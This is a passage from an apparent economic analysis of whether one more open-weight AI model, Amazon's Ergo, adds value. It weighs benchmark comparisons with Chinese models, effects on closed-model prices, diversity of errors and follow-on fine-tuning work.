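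So for at least some large American companies, a Chinese model can be a real substitute. We can't tell from the report how common this is, because the chairs chose companies that use Chinese models. Lambert could still be right that people greatly underestimate how many companies refuse to use them.

The chairs want more companies to refuse Chinese models. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of their twelve recommendations, including a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The recommendations are not law. Some government departments already ban Chinese models such as DeepSeek's, but private companies can still use them, according to a CNBC report quoted on Slashdot.

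If Congress adopted the ban, a contractor that runs Qwen would have to replace it with an American or European model. The marginal benefit of the next American open model would rise, even though neither it nor Qwen had changed. Attackers would keep using whichever models they liked, so the marginal risk would stay about the same. The marginal benefit of a new model therefore depends partly on whether governments restrict existing ones.

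Chinese developers and officials could have a similar effect. According to the House report, new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. Companies could keep the weights they had already downloaded but could not count on getting the next version.

### What Ergo adds, and for whom

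Amazon released Ergo eleven days after the House report. The company told Mzekandaba (2026), in *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo*, that customers had asked for an open-weight model from an American provider. The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) also describes the model as aimed at businesses that want an alternative to Chinese models.

On capability alone, Ergo adds fairly little to what was already open. In Amazon's own comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro beats it on three of the four public coding tests and on all five public tests of science, machine learning and professional work. Ergo leads on the remaining public coding test and on three internal ones.

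Ergo adds more for a buyer who can't use Kimi. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a public coding test, Kimi scored 63.3 and Ergo 46.2. France's Mistral Large 4 scored 30.1, and Inkling 2 Small, the next-best American open model in the comparison, scored 12.9. Ergo therefore adds 33 points for a buyer who insists on an American open model, 16 for one who would also accept a French model, and nothing for one who can use Kimi.

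Amazon ran these tests itself, but the results were similar on AutomationBench-AA, a test of professional work with an independently run leaderboard. Ergo scored 70.0, compared with 73.3 for Kimi, 57.8 for Mistral and 49.7 for the next American model. Ergo's advantage doesn't extend to every kind of work. On GDPval-AA, another test of professional tasks, it scored 86.2, below Inkling 2 Small's 88.4.

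| User | Open models already usable | What Ergo adds |
|---|---|---|
| Federal contractor whose client forbids Chinese models | Mistral Large 4, Inkling 2 Small | A much better coding model, if the contractor can run it |
| Start-up with no such restriction | Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM-5.3 | Little on most public tests, but some savings in time and cost |
| Attacker | Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM-5.3, with safeguards removed if necessary | Probably little, though coding tests can't establish this |

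How much the contractor gains from Ergo depends on its hardware and on whether it can send its data to a closed model. The smallest official version of Ergo takes up 626 gigabytes and needs at least four or eight current data-centre GPUs, depending on the type, so a small contractor may be unable to run it. A contractor that is free to send its data to a closed model can already use Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 65.2 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, so Ergo's main attraction for it is price. On Amazon's coding tasks, Ergo cost a tenth as much as Opus but failed more often, and The Rundown AI warns that retries and human review could reduce the savings.

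Amazon's hosting service may send requests for Ergo to data centres anywhere in the world and offers no option to process them only in the EU. A hospital that has to keep patient data in Europe would therefore need to run Ergo on its own servers, as it would with Kimi.

KIberblick sees no compelling reason for the start-up to switch from Kimi, GLM or DeepSeek to Ergo. But on the held-out coding tasks where Ergo scored almost seven points higher than Kimi, it also took about a third less time and cost about a tenth less per task. A start-up whose work resembles Amazon's might find those gains worth switching for.

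The attacker's row is the least certain. GLM-5.3 scored below Ergo on all seven coding tests in Amazon's comparison, yet NIST had singled it out for its cyber capability. Coding scores are therefore a poor guide to how useful a model is for attacks, and only a direct test of both models could show whether Ergo is more dangerous. Ergo's speed is less of a concern because the fastest speeds Amazon advertises depend on Amazon's own hardware, where the company can watch for misuse and close accounts.

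If that direct test found no advance, the case for Ergo would depend mostly on how many users are in the contractor's position. Who adopts Ergo should provide some evidence. If most of its users are companies that were already running Qwen or Kimi without difficulty, its American origin added less than Amazon implies in its pitch.

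## Competition: what one more open model does to prices

An open model can help people who never use it if it makes other developers charge less. A company that pays for Claude might get a lower price because of Ergo without downloading it. Comparing the capabilities of two open models doesn't measure this benefit. But each new competitor in a market usually lowers prices by less than the one before, so the price benefit of another release may shrink as open models accumulate.

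### Why later entrants matter less

The standard example is Antoine Augustin Cournot's nineteenth-century model of competition. Several firms sell the same product and have the same cost per unit. Each firm chooses how much to sell, taking its rivals' sales as given, and the price settles where buyers will buy the total amount. Demand is linear, so each one-dollar drop in price adds the same number of sales.

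Consumer surplus is what buyers would have been willing to pay minus what they do pay. It is largest when the price equals the cost. With n firms:

share of maximum consumer surplus = (n / (n + 1))²

Suppose the keenest buyer would pay $13 and each unit costs $1 to supply.

| Firms | Price | Consumer surplus (% of maximum) | Buyers' and firms' gains combined (% of maximum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7.00 | 25 | 75 |
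| 2 | $5.00 | 44 | 89 |
| 5 | $3.00 | 69 | 97 |
| 6 | $2.71 | 73 | 98 |

Adding a second firm lowers the price by $2, but adding a sixth lowers it by only 29 cents. Most of what buyers gain from the sixth firm is money that the other five lose, so the combined gain to buyers and firms rises by less than one percentage point.

The sixth firm also takes five-sixths of its sales from the other five, which economists call business stealing. Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency*, showed that when firms sell the same product and each pays a fixed cost to enter, this effect attracts more firms than is best for society. An entrant counts the customers it takes from rivals as a gain, although society gains little when they switch. In AI the fixed cost is mostly training. A developer with a finished model has already paid it, so the argument counts more against training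 a duplicate than against publishing one.

Bresnahan and Reiss (1991), in *Entry and Competition in Concentrated Markets*, found that almost all of the effect of entry on competition came from the second and third firms in a market. Once a market had three to five firms, the next one made little difference. They studied doctors, dentists, pharmacists, plumbers and tyre dealers in isolated American towns, and estimated how many residents a town needed to support one firm, two firms and so on. If two firms need more than twice as many residents as one, competition has probably cut the profit on each customer.

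Drug prices keep falling for longer as more makers enter. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Generic Competition and Drug Prices* (2019) compared generic prices with the branded drug's price before generics arrived. With one generic maker the price was 39% lower, with two 54%, with four 79%, and with six or more over 95%. The second maker therefore took off only 15 more percentage points, but the fifth and sixth together still took off more than 16. Popular drugs attract more makers, which may explain part of this pattern.

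### One model, many hosts

When a drug's patent expires, many manufacturers can sell the same pill. Similarly, when a developer publishes a model's weights, any company with enough chips can sell access to it. So the number of competitors depends on how many companies host open models, and one popular model may be enough to attract many hosts.

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) found 16 hosts for the open model DeepSeek-V3 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that connects software developers to hundreds of models. Only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. Claude Sonnet 4 had five sellers, but all charged the same price, which suggests that Anthropic set it.

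In Cournot's model of competition, 16 competitors would give buyers 89% of the maximum consumer surplus. If hosts compete directly on price, even a few could push the price close to the cost of serving the model. A second open model of equal quality would then do little to lower prices, because mostly the same hosts would serve it at a similar cost.

In practice, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, hosts often charged very different prices for identical weights, and faster hosts tended to charge more. In the month to early December 2025, 137 open models on OpenRouter had a single host and only 14 had ten or more.

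Licences can also keep hosts out. Moonshot AI lets small and medium-sized operators run Kimi K3 themselves but restricts large cloud companies from selling it as a service, according to Xinhua's *오픈AI발 가격 경쟁에 중국 LLM도 가세...상용화 역량이 성패 가른다* (2026). In July, ChinaTechNews' *maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk* (2026) reported that Moonshot itself charged $15 for about 750,000 words of Kimi K3's output, compared with $4.40 for GLM-5.2 and 87 cents for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Kimi K3 is very large and therefore expensive to serve, so weak competition between hosts is only one possible reason for its price. If weak competition is an important reason, an equally capable model with a freer licence could lower prices considerably.

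### How an open model limits closed prices

The main reply to the case for shrinking benefits concerns people who use closed models. Suppose a closed model is worth $10 a task to a user, the best open model is worth $7, and each costs $1 to serve. Competition between hosts brings the open model's price down to $1, so the user can gain $6 a task by choosing it. The closed developer has to offer at least as good a deal, which means it cannot charge more than $4:

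highest closed price = value of closed model − (value of open model − price of open model)

If someone then releases an open model worth $8, the highest possible price of the closed model falls to $3. People who use the closed model can save up to $1 a task without using the new open one.

| Open models available | Best gain from an open model, per task | Highest closed price |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $10.00 |
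| One worth $7 | $6.00 | $4.00 |
| Two worth $7 | $6.00 | $4.00 |
| One worth $7 and one worth $8 | $7.00 | $3.00 |
| Two worth $7, one costing only $0.50 to serve | $6.50 | $3.50 |

A duplicate leaves the ceiling at $4. A new model lowers it only if it is better than the best existing open model or costs users less. Freer licensing can also lower it. If a restrictive licence had kept the first open model's price at $3, the closed developer could have charged $6, and an equally good model that anyone could host would have brought that down to $4.

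In this example, the first open model cuts the price ceiling by $6 a task, and the improvement cuts it by only $1. That smaller benefit could still be a lot of money. If a closed model handles 100 million tasks, a $1 cut would save its users $100 million.

Most of that saving is a transfer from the closed developer to its customers. Society as a whole gains only if the lower price leads people to do useful tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Demirer and colleagues estimated that a 10% price cut goes with slightly more than 10% extra use. But they relied on daily price differences between hosts of the same model, so part of the extra use probably came from customers switching hosts, and total demand for AI may respond less.

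Cheaper closed models help ordinary users more reliably than they help attackers, because the developer can still close attackers' accounts. But this difference counts against the symmetry argument only when the new open model lowers the ceiling on closed-model prices. If it does so by being more capable than existing open models, it may also give attackers a better tool to download.

### Do closed prices respond?

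In the example, the closed developer has to respond because every user would switch for a better deal, but real users are much slower to switch. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost 87% less than closed ones with the same test scores, after accounting for differences such as age and how much text a model can process at once. If scores captured everything users wanted, those closed models would have to roughly match the open models' prices or lose their customers.

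For most of 2025, developers of closed models rarely cut prices or launched cheaper models. Closed models changed price in only 1.8% of weekly observations, compared with 5.5% for open models. Weighted by use, the figures were 0.9% and 10.5%. New closed models tended to launch at the same price as their predecessors. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 cost the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Nagle and Yue tried to measure how much users were giving up by choosing closed models. On OpenRouter between May and September 2025, closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open ones $0.23, yet closed models handled about 80% of the tokens. Many closed models scored lower than a cheaper open model. For instance, Qwen 235B beat GPT-4.1 on science and coding tests at about a tenth of the price, but GPT-4.1 was far more popular.

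They then simulated moving all the work done by such closed models to cheaper, higher-scoring open models, which cut average prices by about 70%. Across the whole market, this would have saved users an estimated $24.8 billion in 2025. The total is rough because OpenRouter handles less than 1% of the market. Some users may also have had good reasons to stay with closed models, such as the cost of switching or their trust in a supplier.

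The $24.8 billion in savings is better evidence against releasing more open models than for it. The savings were available from models that already existed, and users did not take them. Another model with the same price and quality would have given them little new reason to switch.

Nagle and Yue also asked what would happen if open models disappeared and their users had to buy the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. Spending would rise by only 1.0–3.5% of the platform's revenue, or $350 million to $1.23 billion across the market. This is the saving from all open models together, so one more would save less. The calculation holds closed prices fixed, so it leaves out any savings from open models keeping those prices down.

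Users have become more willing to switch since then. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 62% of OpenRouter's tokens in a week of January 2026 and 23% in a week of July. Use of these closed models still almost tripled, because total traffic grew nearly eightfold. One start-up, Lindy, reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. Customers like Lindy give closed developers a stronger reason to cut prices than users who ignored cheaper models in 2025 did.

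Chinese prices provide some more direct evidence of a ceiling. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) cites industry reports that DeepSeek had anchored prices in China since early 2025, even for users who never switched to it. This fits the example, but the reports don't show what prices would have been without DeepSeek.

### Prices before and after open releases

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) looked for a date when model prices began to fall faster. It compared prices before and after each possible date, with about 16 before and 44 after, and found the clearest change in May 2024. DeepSeek had just released its open model V2 at $0.14 per million input tokens, and in July OpenAI launched GPT-4o mini at $0.15.

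Du attributes the change to competition, but OpenAI also launched the much cheaper GPT-4o in May, and the test can't separate the two releases. Du also chose the date that gave the strongest result, so the reported 0.5% probability of a chance finding is too low. Prices of the cheapest models halved about every 1.1 years, while flagship prices followed no clear trend. If open models do push closed prices down, the effect seems strongest where cheap open substitutes are available.

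Larger price cuts came in the summer of 2026. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on July 16. Two weeks later, OpenAI cut the price of its small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80%, from $1 to $0.20 per million input tokens and from $6 to $1.20 per million output tokens. Woolf (2026) points out in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* that without the cut, Luna would have lost to DeepSeek V4-Pro in OpenAI's own comparison of quality and cost per task.

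OpenAI also cut the price of its mid-range model, Terra, by 20%, making it cheaper than Kimi K3. ifeng's *中美AI大模型竞争加剧* (2026), a Chinese news report, presented these cuts as a response to Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, and noted that OpenAI had not yet lowered the price of its flagship.

More price cuts followed in August. According to Huxiu's *中国AI涨价美国降价* (2026), Google launched Gemini 3.7 Flash at half its predecessor's price, and OpenAI cut the price of its flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, for three months, from $5 to $4 for input and from $30 to $20 for output. Anthropic cancelled a planned 50% price increase for Claude Sonnet 5.

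The timing fits a price ceiling, but there are other explanations. OpenAI attributed the cuts to more efficient serving, and Anthropic said it wanted to give customers predictable costs. American developers were also competing with one another. And V4-Pro was already available when OpenAI launched Luna at the higher price in June, so if V4-Pro set the ceiling, OpenAI charged more than that for about five weeks.

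Some open models became more expensive during the same period. Huxiu reports that Kimi K3's output price was over 3.5 times its predecessor's and that DeepSeek had announced large price increases. The more an open model costs, the less it holds down closed models' prices, so a price increase can undo some of the benefit of better quality unless independent hosts offer the model for less.

### Whose customers a new model takes

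Investors seem to have expected Kimi K3 to hurt other Chinese AI developers most. Between July 15 and 17, shares in Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, fell by 35.1%, and shares in MiniMax, another developer of open models, fell by 17.1%. Taboga compares these losses with falls of 5.0% for OpenAI and 1.8% for Anthropic, as measured by thinly traded futures on their expected share prices. Alibaba, which develops open models but also has many other businesses, lost 0.7%.

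This looks like business stealing. Kimi K3 was priced near frontier models and cost over three times as much as GLM-5.2 to run through the same set of tests. Taboga interprets its release as adding one more credible supplier at an existing price, which threatens firms that mainly sell models more than firms that also own software, data centres or a large customer base.

We can't tell from share prices whether investors expected Zhipu to lose customers or to have to cut its prices, and buyers would gain more from price cuts. Other news also moved the market that week, including company earnings and renewed conflict between the United States and Iran. Taboga therefore treats the pattern as descriptive, not as proof of Kimi K3's effect.

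Usage data suggest that new models differ in how much business they take from existing ones. Demirer and colleagues found that new versions of Anthropic's Sonnet mainly took users from older versions of Sonnet. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 grew quickly without immediately taking users from other models, perhaps because they made new uses worthwhile. These are all closed models, but a new open model could likewise replace its predecessor, take customers from a rival or expand the market.

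### Lower profits and new investment

Lower prices may also leave developers with less money to build better models. In the earlier example, an open model worth $8 instead of $7 cuts the closed developer's profit from $3 to $2 a task, or from $300 million to $200 million on 100 million tasks. If the next model costs $250 million to develop, the developer could have paid for it before the release but not after.

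Users of open models could lose too. Artzi points out that if open developers have been training on the outputs of closed models, as some closed developers claim, then open developers are relying on research that closed developers paid for. Less spending by closed developers would then slow the progress of open models as well.

This pressure can also lead a closed developer to invest more. In the example, the developer's profit per task equals the value of its lead over the best open model. Once that lead shrinks, the developer can restore its profit only by improving its model or serving it more cheaply. Whether it invests more or less depends on how long it expects a new lead to last and whether it can raise the money.

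Investment has not collapsed so far. Taboga reports that quarterly revenue at Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026, well after DeepSeek R1 had alarmed investors. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 eight days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, although Anthropic must have begun training the model much earlier. Investment might have grown even faster without open competitors.

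A duplicate should do little damage to closed developers' profits, since it doesn't lower the price ceiling. It is more likely to hurt the developer of the open model it duplicates, who may then have less reason to release a better model that would lower the ceiling.

### Why developers publish anyway

Developers give away weights partly because they expect to learn from what other people build. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, studied 95 open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and OpenAI, using monthly data from July 2023 to October 2025. They scored each model's openness on six features, including its licence and how much the developer disclosed about its training data. They then estimated how openness affected how many developers built on a model, and how those developers' work affected the quality of its successor.

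Jamison and Yu estimate that the immediate benefits of openness covered less than half of its immediate costs, and conclude that developers are mainly investing in later models. They inferred the costs by assuming that each developer had chosen the most profitable degree of openness. They also assumed a short-run value of 2.5 per adopter, but when they used the resulting costs to estimate that value, they got 0.03. Repeating the procedure to reconcile the two figures was unstable, so the exact split between present and future benefits is uncertain.

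Every model in the sample had downloadable weights, so the study compares degrees of openness among published models. It cannot measure how much a developer gains by publishing weights instead of keeping them private.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) use a theoretical model to explain why more openness may not lower prices (*The Economics of AI Foundation Models*). In it, a developer chooses what fee to charge for its AI model and how open to make it, and a customer builds an application. A rival developer arrives later. Openness makes the first developer's AI model easier to adapt, but it also helps the customer switch to the rival. Meanwhile, the experience the customer gains with the first AI model gives it a reason to stay.

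If that experience is valuable enough, the developer charges a low fee at first to attract the customer and earns more later. A law requiring full openness can make this strategy fail, because the customer would leave as soon as the rival arrived. The developer then raises its initial fee to earn what it can before then. The higher fee can discourage the customer from building the application and leave society worse off. This problem may disappear if the customer's experience is also useful with the rival's model.

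This result doesn't apply directly to a model that anyone can host for free, because the model's developer can't charge every user a fee. It is more relevant to restricted licences like Kimi K3's. Moonshot could respond to a new competitor by changing the fees or conditions it sets for large hosts, so an estimate of the competitor's effect on prices should not assume they would stay the same.

Jamison and Yu's results suggest that a duplicate model could also slow an existing open model's improvement by drawing developers away from it. They found that having 100 more developers build on a model was associated with an increase of about 0.05 in its successor's quality, on a scale from 0 to 1 where the average model in their sample scored 0.21. The estimate is imprecise. Whether the best open models then improve faster or slower depends on how much of the developers' work can be applied to both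 models.

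## Whether benefits compound through diversity and follow-on work

Another open model can do some good even if it is no more capable than existing ones and prices stay the same. People who argue this often combine three claims that have different implications for the next release: variety helps more users find a model that suits them, different models make different mistakes, and every model gives other people something to build on. The value of variety should shrink as models accumulate, and a model that makes the same mistakes as existing models offers no protection against those mistakes. Follow-on work, meaning the fine-tuned versions, tools, research and products that people build on a model, is the benefit most likely to grow.

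### More models to choose from

Economists often measure the value of choice with the logit model. Suppose that n AI models are equally good on average, but that each user likes some better than others, perhaps for their style or their skill at a particular task. The logit model treats a user's liking for each AI model as the average plus a random amount, drawn separately for each one. Every user then picks a favourite, which on average is worth:

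value of choosing among n models = average value + ln n + a constant

Here "ln" is the natural logarithm, and the unit depends on how much tastes vary. The second model adds ln 2, or 0.69, and the eleventh adds ln(11/10), or 0.10. The gain keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. Even an eleventh model that is one unit worse on average than the other ten adds 0.04, because a few users prefer it. The earlier formula for marginal benefit gives that model a value of zero, since it assumes everyone agrees on which model is best.

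However, the logit model overstates the value of near-copies. In the classic example, half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus, and the town then adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. The model predicts that a third of commuters will use each option and that the value of choice will rise by ln(3/2), or about 0.41. But the blue bus gives drivers no new reason to leave their cars, and nobody gains anything. The error arises because the model treats each commuter's taste for the blue bus as independent of their taste for the red one, when anyone who dislikes one will also dislike the other.

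In *Unobserved Product Differentiation in Discrete-Choice Models*, Ackerberg and Rysman (2005) showed that this problem can distort estimates of how much buyers gain from new products, even in more elaborate versions of the logit model. They proposed estimating from the data how crowded a market becomes as firms add products. A similar but simple correction multiplies ln n by a number from 0 for exact copies to 1 for completely distinct products. If that number were 0.2 for open models, the second model would add 0.14 and the eleventh would add 0.02.

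Some open models clearly differ from existing ones in the languages they handle well or in their size. Hugging Face (2026) reports that people tend to use models from their own region, often because those models represent their languages best. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models and found that those with under 10 billion parameters accounted for roughly 75% of downloads. A small model that is good at Korean may therefore add more variety than another huge model built mainly for coding in English.

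Users can also create variety by adapting a model they already have. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that this could make the behaviour of AI applications more diverse. This is a good reason to have open models, but it also means that the next one adds less, because people can already customise the existing ones.

Customisation doesn't supply every kind of variety, though. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced family relationships among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Fine-tuned versions usually listed fewer languages than their parent models, with a strong shift towards English. Two versions of the same parent also resembled each other more than either resembled the parent, which suggests that developers tend to change models in similar ways. The comparison used tags such as licence, language and task, so it doesn't show how similarly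 the models behave. But the language results suggest that a new model built for a neglected language could add something that fine-tuning isn't providing.

### Whether different models fail differently

Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many people rely on the same algorithm, by analogy with a field of identical crops that a single disease can destroy. The obvious danger is a sudden shock, but *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that monoculture can also do harm in normal conditions.

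They imagine two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates with either its own human evaluator or a shared algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking, whereas the evaluators make independent mistakes. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available.

If both firms use the algorithm, the one that hires second must take the algorithm's second choice. If it used its own evaluator instead, it would sometimes disagree with its rival about who was best and could then hire its own first choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two conditions on the errors in rankings, there is always some algorithm that is more accurate than the evaluators and that both firms would choose, even though their hires would be worse overall than if both used their own evaluators.

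Suppose three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. Each evaluator ranks them correctly 50% of the time, and the algorithm does so 53% of the time. Each ranks them at random the rest of the time. If both firms use evaluators, their two hires are worth a combined 12.71 on average. If both use the algorithm, the total falls to 12.65, yet each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does. The loss is tiny, and it disappears if the 53% figure rises above about 54%. In this example, diversity makes up for only a small disadvantage in accuracy.

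A slightly weaker open model could therefore be worth having because it errs independently. But in this example each firm would still choose the more accurate tool, so releasing the weaker model would not produce that benefit. The harm from monoculture may also be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in another model of hiring and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare in that setting.

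Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. In a second comparison, of 71 models, the figures were 60% and 33%. Models from the same company tended to agree more. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. If that pattern continues as open models improve, the next release will offer less protection against shared mistakes.

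Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms using language models to screen real CVs for the same job, with each firm interviewing its top quarter of applicants. If every firm had used the same model, 75% of applicants would have received no interviews, compared with 0.3% if each firm had ranked applicants independently at random. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none, though some of those applicants may have been unsuitable. Using different models therefore left out far fewer people than using the same one, but still as many as five or six independent random rankings would have.

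Forecasting shows even more overlap. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast the answers to 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. For human forecasters, the figure is typically 0.1 to 0.3. If n equally accurate forecasters have errors with correlation ρ, averaging their forecasts leaves the following share of one forecaster's squared error:

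remaining error = ρ + (1 − ρ)/n

| Forecasts averaged | Remaining error if ρ = 0.77 | Remaining error if ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 89% | 60% |
| 3 | 85% | 47% |
| 10 | 79% | 28% |
| 11 | 79% | 27% |

With a correlation of 0.77, averaging more models cannot bring the error below 77% of a single model's. A model that errs differently would help much more. If someone already averages two models with that correlation, adding a third whose errors have a correlation of only 0.2 with theirs lowers the error to 59%, compared with 85% if the third is like the other two.

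Distillation makes a model like that less likely, because a developer who trains one model to reproduce another's answers will probably pass on some of its mistakes. In one striking case, Kim and colleagues found that when Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. Neither company had announced any connection between the two models, so the cause is unknown. A user who checked one model's answers against the other's would have caught almost none of these shared errors.

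A distilled model can still add other kinds of variety. DeepSeek's small distilled versions of R1, for example, can run on ordinary computers. But anyone who cites a distilled model as a safeguard against shared mistakes should first measure how often it makes the same mistakes as the model it was trained to imitate.

### How much credit a model deserves for later work

Scotchmer (1991), in *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, explained how to value an invention that leads to others. If the later invention would have been impossible without the earlier one, the earlier one's value includes the value that the later one adds. If the earlier invention only made the later one cheaper to develop, its value includes the saving. If it only made the later one arrive sooner, its value includes the benefit of the time gained.

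The credit an open model deserves for follow-on work depends on what else people could have built on. According to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, Cursor made its Composer coding model by fine-tuning a large Chinese open model. Suppose, with invented figures, that Composer is worth $100 million and that a version built on the next-best open model would have been worth $95 million at the same cost. The model Cursor chose then deserves credit for $5 million, but it would have deserved much more if no other suitable model had existed. So follow-on work can be very valuable in total even when the next release adds little to that value.

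The best theoretical case for growing benefits comes from Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998), which treats new ideas as combinations of old ones. Each new idea can be paired with every existing one, so the second idea adds one possible pair and the tenth adds nine. If each open model counted as an idea and a fixed share of pairs proved useful, each release would add more useful pairs than the one before.

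Weitzman also pointed out that people may run out of capacity to develop ideas before they run out of combinations. Suppose developers can test 20 pairs of models a month. Nine models already give them 36 pairs. A tenth raises the total to 45, but the developers still test only 20. If they choose at random, about four tests will involve the new model and replace tests of older pairs. The tenth model then helps only if its pairs are better than the ones developers stop testing. AI agents that can test combinations cheaply might raise this limit.

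Developers sometimes combine open models by merging their weights. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) studied downloads from Hugging Face between 2020 and 2025. Among the most popular models, merged ones accounted for 3.8% of downloads in 2023 and 1.3% in 2025. Merging usually requires models with the same architecture, so many pairs can't be merged.

Ideas are easier to combine than weights. For example, a developer can combine a training method from one model's technical report with a dataset from another project. But a company can publish its training method in a technical report and still keep the weights private, so this recombination is only partly a benefit of publishing weights.

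### Which models people build on

Hugging Face had 2,669,509 public models on February 28, 2026, according to *Learning From the Best* (2026). Very few attract much follow-on work. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (Bhandari, Chen and Gao, 2025) found that 52 of 4,121 base models, or 1.3%, accounted for 80% of all fine-tuned versions. Those 52 averaged about 300 times as many fine-tuned versions per model as the rest.

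Downloads are similarly concentrated. Longpre and colleagues studied 851,000 models and found that 2,875 of them accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. Hugging Face gives the same percentage for the 200 most popular models, which looks like a mix-up, because Longpre and colleagues assembled their 2,875 models by combining the top 200 from each week.

The leading models change over time. Lambert and Brand found that Alibaba's Qwen family was the basis for 1% of new derivatives (models made by modifying another model) in January 2024 and 69% in February 2026. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%. A newcomer can therefore become the standard choice, but these figures are shares, so they don't measure how many Qwen derivatives people would otherwise have built on Meta's Llama.

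Counts of derivatives also depend heavily on the definition. Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models in a summer 2026 report quoted by Constellation Research. Alibaba counts over 300,000 for Qwen, according to Fortune (2026).

Many derivatives involve little new work, so counting them overstates how much innovation a model leads to. Laufer and colleagues give the example of IBM's Granite 3.1, which had 18 direct derivatives. Thirteen were quantised copies, which store the weights less precisely to save memory, and only five were fine-tuned versions. Quantised copies are useful to people with modest hardware. In the year to August 2025, three groups that specialise in repackaging models accounted for over 22% of downloads, according to Longpre and colleagues.

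It is hard to predict which releases will succeed. Bhandari and colleagues modeled the number of fine-tuned versions using a formula that other researchers had used to predict citations of scientific papers. In it, interest in a model rises and then fades, and the number of fine-tuned versions levels off at e^λ − 1, where λ measures the model's appeal relative to others. Raising λ from 4 to 5 increases the total from about 54 versions to about 147, so a small difference in appeal has a large effect.

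The formula fitted most models reasonably well, but its forecast for DeepSeek R1, based on 20 days of data, was 1.3 billion downloads within 75 days. More than a year after R1's release, all the non-Qwen models that Lambert and Brand tracked had only about 1.1 billion downloads combined.

OpenAI's gpt-oss did better than its early critics might have expected. Lambert and Brand compared models' downloads with targets based on each model's size and age. The larger gpt-oss model reached roughly 17 to 20 times its target, while DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 4.7 fell well short of theirs. Lambert and Brand think this may reflect the continuing popularity of American models. Automated software inflates download counts, and they don't measure whether people built anything good with gpt-oss, but it clearly found users despite the existing Chinese alternatives.

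A typical additional release will probably lead to almost no follow-on work. Its expected benefit comes mostly from the small chance that it becomes one of the few models that many people build on. Even then, its net contribution would be smaller than its number of derivatives suggests, because people would have done some of that work with another model.

### What compounding would require

The benefits compound only if a new model leads to work that would not otherwise have happened and that work makes later models more useful. Downloads of the models that Lambert and Brand track grew sixfold in the year to March 2026, so developers are not just dividing a fixed amount of activity among more models. But better models and rising demand for AI could explain this growth even if the number of models contributed nothing.

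Hugging Face puts the average period of engagement with a model at about six weeks, but some of the work lasts longer. *Open AI in the Wild* describes how people who run open models share datasets, tests and software that remain useful after they move on to another model. These resources are the best evidence that benefits compound, but developers can create them with existing models. A new release can even slow this work if it isn't compatible with the community's software, because volunteers then have to get it running instead of improving the tools.

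The benefits of diversity are also in tension with those of shared work, because spreading users across different models protects best against shared mistakes, while fine-tuned add-ons and expertise accumulate faster when many people use the same model. Kapoor and colleagues make the related point that heavy customisation fragments the use of open models and weakens their economies of scale. A new model that drew half of Qwen's users might reduce shared failures, but it would also split the community that maintains Qwen's add-ons. A better version of Qwen could build on that community's work without splitting it, but would add little diversity.

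The benefits are more likely to compound within a successful family of models than across all open releases. Lambert and Brand found that six small Qwen3 models had 32.9 million downloads in February 2026, about as many as all models from OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Many of those users will probably adopt the next Qwen model, while an unknown developer will have to find new users for an equally capable one.

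### Harmful variety and harmful follow-on work

More variety can also help fraudsters and hackers, who need different languages and have different hardware, and who can use the same shared tools as everyone else. Some people on the forum studied in *Open AI in the Wild* chose open models partly to avoid restrictions on what a model will say. That motive is often harmless, but criminals can use the same unrestricted models.

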